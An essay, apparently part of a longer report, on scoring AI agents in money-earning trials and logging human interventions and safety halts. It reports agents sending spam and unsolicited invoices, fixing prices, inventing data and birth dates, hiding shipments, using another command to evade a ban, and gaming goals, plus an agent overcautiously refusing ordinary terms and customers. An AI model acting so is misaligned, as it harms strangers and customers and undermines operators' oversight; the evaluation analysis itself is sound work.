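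Quinn considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive. In its recorded reasoning, it concluded that the invoices were a legitimate sales action because the recipients had already received a free check of their software. A written rule against billing people who had ordered nothing would have made that conclusion much harder to reach.

The loose rules don't fully explain the invoices, because the other five agents had the same instructions and sent none. Stricter rules might have hidden this difference, which is useful to readers who want to know how models behave when nobody has forbidden anything. But strangers had to deal with the spam and the invoices, so it is better to leave the rules loose in a simulated market.

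Poor tools may also encourage bad conduct. In the first trial, Saul turned to paid testers, and to bulk email to people who had signed up to try early versions, only after bot checks and login errors had blocked its other plans. Saul was only one agent, so the obstacles may not have caused this behavior. An operator that forbids dishonest ways of finding customers should still check that its agents can use the honest ones.

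### Unclear rules and cautious agents

If a rule is unclear, the same model may interpret it differently at different times. In a simulation with competing vending machines, Opus 4.8 reasoned that nothing in the rules forbade fixing prices with rivals, so it joined an agreement and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. On another occasion it declined such an agreement as "probably against the rules". Andon Labs thought that when the model refused to act unethically, it was mainly to avoid the consequences. A clear ban with a stated penalty would probably have prevented the price-fixing.

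GPT-6.2 Astra was far more cautious in MMM-Bench. According to Faisal, the customers it turned away over the 24-hour rule included a Santa actor who was available within the time limit.

Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, although none of the four rules told it to. The refusal would have kept it from using any service that required acceptance, and it probably lost some business as a result. The amount is unknown because Astra had also decided that it would earn the most by doing nothing. Neon got through sign-up forms by inventing birth dates. If an operator writes strict rules and enforces them weakly, the most obedient agent loses the most.

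An operator could let cautious agents do more business, without permitting any agent to spam, by adding examples to the rules. For instance, it could state that an agent may accept ordinary terms of service on the company's behalf, and that a booking confirmed within 24 hours counts as delivery.

Good conduct doesn't have to reduce an agent's earnings. GPT-6 Astra earned more than both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 without lying. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its recent predecessors and earned less, but Andon Labs mostly describes ordinary business mistakes. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7's. Deception may explain part of the price difference, since Andon Labs had caught Opus 4.7 deceiving others.

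### Scoring income from a broken rule

Quinn billed strangers for work they never ordered, and its 50 invoices averaged $247. If two of them had paid that amount, Quinn would have received $494, more than all seven agents together spent from their accounts. It would have been the only agent to make a cash profit and would have won the trial.

Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and spends $700. It earns $600 from honest sales and $900 from invoices that the rules forbid, so its account shows a profit of $800. If the operator excludes the forbidden income when scoring the test, the agent has lost $100.

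Removing dishonestly earned income shows what the honest part of the business was worth and preserves the rest of the evidence. In a real market, the operator would often have to return the money anyway. The method works less well when the agent gains indirectly. If an agent gets a discount by lying to a supplier about what it pays elsewhere, nobody knows what price it would have negotiated honestly.

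Removal is also a weak deterrent. If the operator detects only half of the forbidden invoices, an agent that sends them still keeps $450 of the $900 on average. The operator would have to deduct $1,800 each time it caught the agent to bring the average gain to zero.

Voiding the whole run is a much stronger deterrent than deducting what the agent gained by breaking a rule, and the operator doesn't have to estimate that gain. It suits fraud, which could close a real company, but is too harsh for small breaches. Few people would discard months of trading over an offer like the one Claudius made during phase two of Project Vend. It offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage, and backed off when another employee objected.

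Leaving voided runs out of an average can also distort it. Suppose an agent starts one business in each of five runs. It makes $100 in each of three runs, and in each of the other two it loses $300 and then starts sending spam. The average result is a loss of $60, but if the operator excludes the two runs with spam, it becomes a profit of $100. The agent looks better because it cheated in its worst runs. A voided run should therefore stay in the average as a loss of all its starting capital.

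The operator can instead leave the balance unchanged and report the misconduct separately. In September, Andon Labs published the balances of three models in its vending simulation and also reported that Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Deducting money afterwards would have been unfair, because Andon Labs tells agents in its published Vending-Bench 2 instructions that they will be judged "solely" on their closing balance.

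An agent's misconduct may matter more to readers interested in safety than how much it earned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. Counts like this are easier to compare between models than estimates of what each cartel earned.

Vending Times described a contest in which Claude Opus 5 and its rivals coordinated prices, and gave $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance. That average came from a separate test in which Opus 5 ran a machine alone, so readers may wrongly connect it with the price coordination.

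In a test that ranks agents by profit, the operator should remove any forbidden income it can trace and publish the number and kind of breaches next to the result. It should void a run only for serious breaches, such as fraud, that it listed before the start. If the test is meant to show how agents behave under pressure to make money, the operator can leave forbidden income in the balance, as long as it reports the misconduct as prominently as the balance.

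## Logging and counting nudges, restarts and halts

An intervention is anything an operator does after the test starts that changes what the agent knows, has or may do, or whether it keeps running. Typing "continue" and buying the agent a laser etching machine each count as one intervention, so an operator who reports only the number of interventions treats them as equal.

### What an intervention supplies

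It is more useful to sort interventions by what they supply: running time, information, resources, new instructions, or a veto.

An operator who keeps a stalled agent going gives it more running time. Saul received an automatic "continue" message at regular intervals, as 褚 describes, whatever Saul was doing, so the message is best treated as part of the scaffold. A person who types "continue" has more influence, because they can choose to send it when the agent is about to give up.

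Operators also differ in how they handle crashes. Saul lost three hours to a browser crash, and nobody at Bottleneck Labs seems to have stepped in. In the iPhone trial, Kapoor and colleagues restarted the scaffold by hand after it crashed. Only the restart counts as an intervention. If the operator also adds money when restarting, the restart is a new attempt.

A correction supplies information. In phase two of Project Vend, an engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions. Claudius and Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, were ready to agree on 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Another employee told them that US law bans such contracts but left the decision to them, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan. The contract would have been illegal, but little money was at stake. A rise to 80 cents a pound would have cost the shop $60.

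Throughout phase two, Anthropic supplied resources, including tools for setting reminders and creating payment links, and gave new instructions as problems appeared. For example, Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", which Anthropic eventually stopped with more forceful prompts. Anthropic's chart of the shop's finances marks when Claudius got customer-tracking software and when new machines opened. Readers would need similar dates for the prompt changes to judge their effect. Anthropic also thanks two people for "some sales advice", but doesn't explain what they advised or whether the agents received it.

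During a vote on a name for Project Vend's AI chief executive, employees persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had won, and it announced that he was the actual chief executive. The overseers vetoed this and gave the job back to the AI, Seymour Cash. The veto overruled an agent, but without it a person would have been in charge of the shop, and the trial would no longer have tested whether AI agents could run it.

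A halt is the broadest veto, because it stops everything the agent is doing. Bottleneck Labs halted Quinn and the agent running on Grok.

### The iPhone trial's five interventions

Kapoor and colleagues want to know the best an agent can do, so they argue that people should be free to step in. A person can clear incidental obstacles by hand in one run, but not in the hundreds a benchmark needs. If an agent can publish an app this year under favourable conditions, many agents may soon do it under ordinary ones, and the companies that run app stores need time to prepare.

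Judging such a run requires an expert, because a long task rarely has a simple pass mark. Publishing the full record lets outside experts check the judgement, though Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a record can contain hundreds of millions of tokens and that readers may miss things.

They want evaluators to record exactly when, why and how people intervene. They also describe ten earlier trials and label the human role in each as "setup-only" (five trials), "monitoring" (two), "collaborative" (two) or "mixed" (one). These labels are too broad for a money-earning test. For example, they label Project Vend "monitoring", although Anthropic rewrote the agents' instructions and its staff corrected the agents' mistakes.

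In their own trial, Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold. They gave it a virtual Mac and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer services. This setup took about eight hours of human work, which a count of interventions does not include. They also did two practice runs and fixed the faults they found. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

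The five interventions included the restart and the team's approval of the release. Two others seem to have been needed because Apple blocks automated clicks on sensitive windows, such as those that confirm a login. When the agent lost track of its login details, a team member suggested reusing the ones it already had. The agent found another key to Apple's system in its notes and used that instead of logging in.

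Kapoor and colleagues attribute the crash to infrastructure, which they describe as a judgement call. But OpenClaw is the scaffold, which is part of the agent. Anyone who plans to use OpenClaw should therefore count the crash as an agent failure, though someone choosing between models can ignore it.

The agent also made a mistake that a count of interventions would not show. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking the team. In their essay on the trial, Kapoor and colleagues therefore count two errors, only one of which needed a person to step in. They suspect that telling the agent it would be judged on avoidable human input encouraged it to make up the number, since asking would have added an intervention to its record.

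### A start-up race with an hour of help a week

A fixed allowance of help gives an agent less reason to hide its problems, because asking carries no penalty until the allowance runs out. Vermeulen's *I'm Giving 7 AI Coding Agents $100 Each to Build a Startup* describes the rules of a race that used such an allowance and began on 20 April 2026. Seven coding agents each had 12 weeks to build a business that earned money. Each could get up to an hour of human help a week, but only for things the AI could not do itself, such as buying a web address. At $50 an hour, the full 12 hours of help would be worth $600, six times the cash each agent received.

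In the test Vermeulen describes in *I Gave 7 AI Agents $100 Each to Build Startups*, an agent asks for help by writing a file. The scaffold turns the file into a request on GitHub, a site for storing code, where a person answers it. The scaffold then copies the answer into another file for the agent to read. This automatically creates a log of what both the agent and the helper wrote.

In *I gave 7 AI agents $100 each to build a startup* (2026), the race's organizer reports that Claude made only two requests for human help in the first few days, but they took 55 of its 60 minutes. GLM made three requests, and Codex sent the same one five times until it got access to email. A count of requests alone would show Claude getting the least help of the three and miss how much of its allowance it had used.

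Gemini made no requests in its first 27 sessions, even though it was stuck on features that needed a person to set them up. It had been writing to the wrong file, a mistake that lasted 28 sessions according to Vermeulen's *AI Startup Race Week 1 Results*. *AI Startup Race Week 2 Results* reports that it had made 12 requests and received two penalties by the end of the second week. A log that listed only the help agents received would have made Gemini look unusually independent in the first few days, so operators should log failed requests too.

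On day 4, Vermeulen concluded that the agents asking for help were winning, and named Claude, Codex and GLM. Ten days later, those three ranked fourth, fifth and sixth out of seven. DeepSeek, which had asked for nothing in the first few days, was second. No agent had earned any revenue by then, so the rankings were mostly a judgement of the products and launch plans. They still give little support to the idea that asking for help early leads to success.

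Some of the largest interventions did not use any of an agent's hour. Partway through the race, the organizer moved Xiaomi's agent to a different scaffold and a newer model, which made it almost a new agent. In its first session after the move, it saved 42 changes to its code, more than in its previous seven sessions combined, and it was in third place by the end of week 2.

On day 9, the organizer changed the instructions of all seven agents, telling each that it was the chief executive and had ten weeks left. Days earlier, the organizer had told a reader that the agents would run "completely unassisted". After the change, four agents turned to finding customers and three did not. *AI Startup Race Week 2 Results* concludes that the prompt matters more than the model. But the same prompt had opposite effects on different agents, which suggests that the model or scaffold matters a great deal.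 No agent kept the old instructions, so it is unclear how many of the four would have changed course anyway.

### How California counted disengagements

California had a similar problem with tests of self-driving cars. From 2014, it required companies to report each year how often a safety driver took control because the technology had failed or the driver was concerned. The state calls each of these takeovers a disengagement.

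In 2016, Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, and the car-parts maker Bosch reported more than 1,400 in 983 miles. On these figures, Bosch's cars needed help thousands of times as often per mile, but Harris points out in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that each company counted disengagements in its own way.

Waymo's drivers took control many thousands of times a year. The company then simulated what each car would have done without the driver, and reported only the cases in which the car would have done something unsafe. It calculated that the car would have hit something in nine of the 124 reported cases.

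The same year of driving therefore gives very different results depending on what counts as help. Waymo's cars needed help about once every 71,000 miles if only collisions count, once every 5,100 miles by the company's own rule, and once every 212 miles if every takeover counts and there were 3,000 of them. Waymo's rule is the most useful because it is meant to count only the times the car needed the driver. But the company uses its own simulation to decide this, so outsiders have to trust that the simulation is realistic.

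By 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles between disengagements and Cruise averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). By then the companies themselves were questioning the value of the data. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, warned that comparing the rates creates "perverse incentives". A company could drive easy motorway miles in California and do its difficult testing in another state.

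The operator of a money-earning test could do much the same by choosing a business that rarely needs a person. An agent that sells downloadable reports will usually have fewer interventions than one that runs a café, even if the café agent is the better manager.

In February 2026, the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) stated that disengagement reports were not designed for comparing companies. The department adopted new rules on 28 April (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies no longer have to report disengagements, but they do have to report system failures, cars stuck in traffic, sudden braking during tests and the total distance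 driven.

The new rules define some of these events in ways that leave less room for judgement. On faster roads, for example, sudden braking means the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Sensors can detect this without anyone deciding whether the car was in danger. When a car is stuck, the company must report how many minutes it was stopped and what it tried before a person moved it.

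The operator of a money-earning test could divide the work in the same way. The scaffold can record every message to the agent, restart, deposit and change to the tools. People can then judge whether the agent needed the help, and readers who disagree can check the record.

### One log, scored four ways

A useful log records the time, trigger, exact words, author and effect of each intervention. The exact words matter because agents can misread them. One agent in the start-up race read a background remark that its website updated whenever it uploaded code, and took it as an order to keep uploading. It used 26 of the 100 updates available that day. The effect matters because an agent may not do what the operator intended. When the organizer forbade one upload command, Codex obeyed but used a different command to publish its site.

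Suppose the lamp seller from the invented case makes a profit of $30,000 in six months, and the operator publishes this log.

| Time | Trigger | Exact words | Author | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 January, 08:10 | The agent stopped after writing a plan | "Continue." | Engineer | It started emailing factories |
| 3 February, 07:40 | The server crashed overnight | None (restart with memory kept) | Engineer | It resumed work after five hours |
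| 20 February, 11:05 | The agent drafted a $40,000 order | "These lamps need 230 volts. American sockets supply 120." | Office manager | It ordered a suitable version |
| 15 March, 16:00 | The agent asked for sales data | "You can now use the market-research service." | Finance manager | It dropped one slow-selling lamp |
| 6 April, 09:00 | Sales had been flat for a month | "You have 12 weeks left. Concentrate on finding customers." | Founder | It doubled its advertising, and sales rose |
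| 12 May, 18:20 | Strangers complained about spam | "Stop all email until I have read the complaints." | Founder | It sent nothing for two days and lost some orders |

The operator can count the interventions, add up the human minutes, estimate what the help would have cost to buy, or ask whether the business would have made a profit without the help. The next table applies the last three methods to each intervention. The prices are what an outside technician, inspector or consultant might charge.

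| Intervention | What it supplied | Human minutes | Market price | Would the business have failed without it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Continue" | Running time | 1 | $1 | Yes |
| Restart | Running time | 60 | $60 | Yes |
| Voltage correction | Information | 2 | $150 | Probably |
| Research service | Resources | 10 | $1,200 | No |
| Message about customers | New instructions | 5 | $200 | Unknown |
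| Email halt | Veto | 180 | $0 | No |
| Total | | 258 | $1,611 | |

The halt took the most time, mainly because the founder had to read and answer the complaints, but it reduced the profit. The business would never have opened without the word "continue", which took the least time. The research service cost far more than anything else and led the agent to drop only one lamp.

The last column comes closest to what most readers want to know, but it is the hardest to fill in. Without the voltage correction, the $30,000 profit would have become a $10,000 loss, assuming the agent would not have noticed the mistake itself and could not have returned or resold the lamps. Sales rose after the founder's message in April, but they might have risen anyway. The column's entries also can't be added together, because the whole profit depended on "continue" and also on the restart.

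In a simulated market, the operator can test such guesses by saving the state of the trial just before a message, then running several copies with the message and several without. In a real market, the operator can at best run separate trials with and without help. One trial in Kapoor and colleagues' survey made a similar comparison. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. On their own, both failed and produced solutions that gamed the goal. Claude Code succeeded with human guidance, which suggests that the guidance as a whole was necessary but doesn't show which parts were.

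The choice of method can also change which agent seems more independent. Suppose a second lamp seller makes the same profit with only one intervention, in March, when the founder spends four minutes telling it to replace its cheap plastic lamp with a brass reading lamp. A product consultant would have charged $2,000 for this advice, and the agent would have lost money without it.

| Method | First agent | Second agent | Who had less help |
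| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of interventions | 6 | 1 | Second agent |
| Human minutes | 258 | 4 | Second agent |
| Market price | $1,611 | $2,000 | First agent |
| Interventions it needed to make a profit | 3 | 1 | Second agent |

The first agent comes out better only when help is measured by market price, but there is a good case that it ran its business more independently. The founder chose the second agent's product, a choice that fails the clerk test, while the first agent depended on a one-word message, a restart and a fact about sockets. Price is still an unreliable guide, because the first agent would have come out worse by that method too if the research service had cost $2,000 instead of $1,200.

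An operator should publish separate figures for each kind of intervention, such as the count and the minutes, instead of one number for the whole log. It can also mark the interventions in which a person made or suggested a business decision. Readers can then look at the restarts to assess reliability and at the advice to assess business sense.

### Advice from customers

Kimi, one of the agents in the start-up race, built a tool for comparing database structures. A Reddit post about the tool drew four technical questions, and Kimi changed its product or website in response to each. No operator told Kimi what to build, but the questions helped it decide what to improve.

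Every business gets advice from customers, and its manager has to decide which advice to follow, so Kimi should get credit for how it responded. But a human handles publicity in the race, so a person presumably made the Reddit post. The operator should log the minutes this took as help and list the customers' questions separately. The questions may have mattered a lot, because Kimi was the only agent with feedback from real users, and it led the race after two weeks.

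The distinction is harder to make when the customers work for the operator, as most of Claudius's did. The employee who knew about the onion law may have spoken up as a customer, a colleague or both. An ordinary shop might also have a customer who knows some law, but few have so many customers who want to see how the shopkeeper reacts. The operator can record each adviser's connection to the company and whether the agent asked for the advice.

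The log should include bad advice as well. Anthropic's employees also tried to buy gold bars from Claudius for less than the market price. If the operator lists only the times customers rescued the agent, the customers will seem more helpful than they were.

Spectators can influence an agent too. Vermeulen invited readers to suggest start-up ideas for the agents and said the best one might become a "surprise event" in the race. An idea that the organizer passes on to an agent is an operator intervention, whoever thought of it.

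### Keeping operators free to halt an agent

Operators should leave safety halts out of any total of human help, but still log when each one began, what caused it and how long it lasted. If readers count every intervention against the agent, an operator who wants a good result has a reason to delay a halt, and strangers then have to put up with the agent's behaviour for longer.

Bottleneck Labs stopped its two agents only after recipients of their emails complained. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second AI agent watch the first and report anything unusual as it happens. They cite AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals. Agents there tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Such a monitor might have noticed Quinn's invoices before the strangers who received them did. It would report only to the operator and not help the agent, so it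 could be acceptable even under the strict view.

The operator can publish its main grounds for a halt in advance, but it has to stay free to act on others, because nobody can list everything an agent might do. An operator could abuse this freedom by stopping an agent in the middle of a bad month and calling it a safety measure. Publishing what triggered the halt makes this harder, especially if the log includes the complaint or the blocked message.

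The operator also has to decide whether the clock stops during a halt. If the agent's conduct caused the halt, the clock should keep running, because a real business would lose those days too. If the halt was a false alarm, the operator can extend the deadline by the length of the halt. This won't fully make up for the lost time, because some customers will have gone elsewhere.

Operators may also act sooner if they can stop only part of an agent's business. Under California's older rules for self-driving cars, the state could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it rarely did. The new rules also let it limit the number of cars, their hours or the area they cover. Similarly, an operator that can block an agent's spam emails while leaving its shop open has less to lose by stepping in early. It can still find out whether the shop makes money without the spam.
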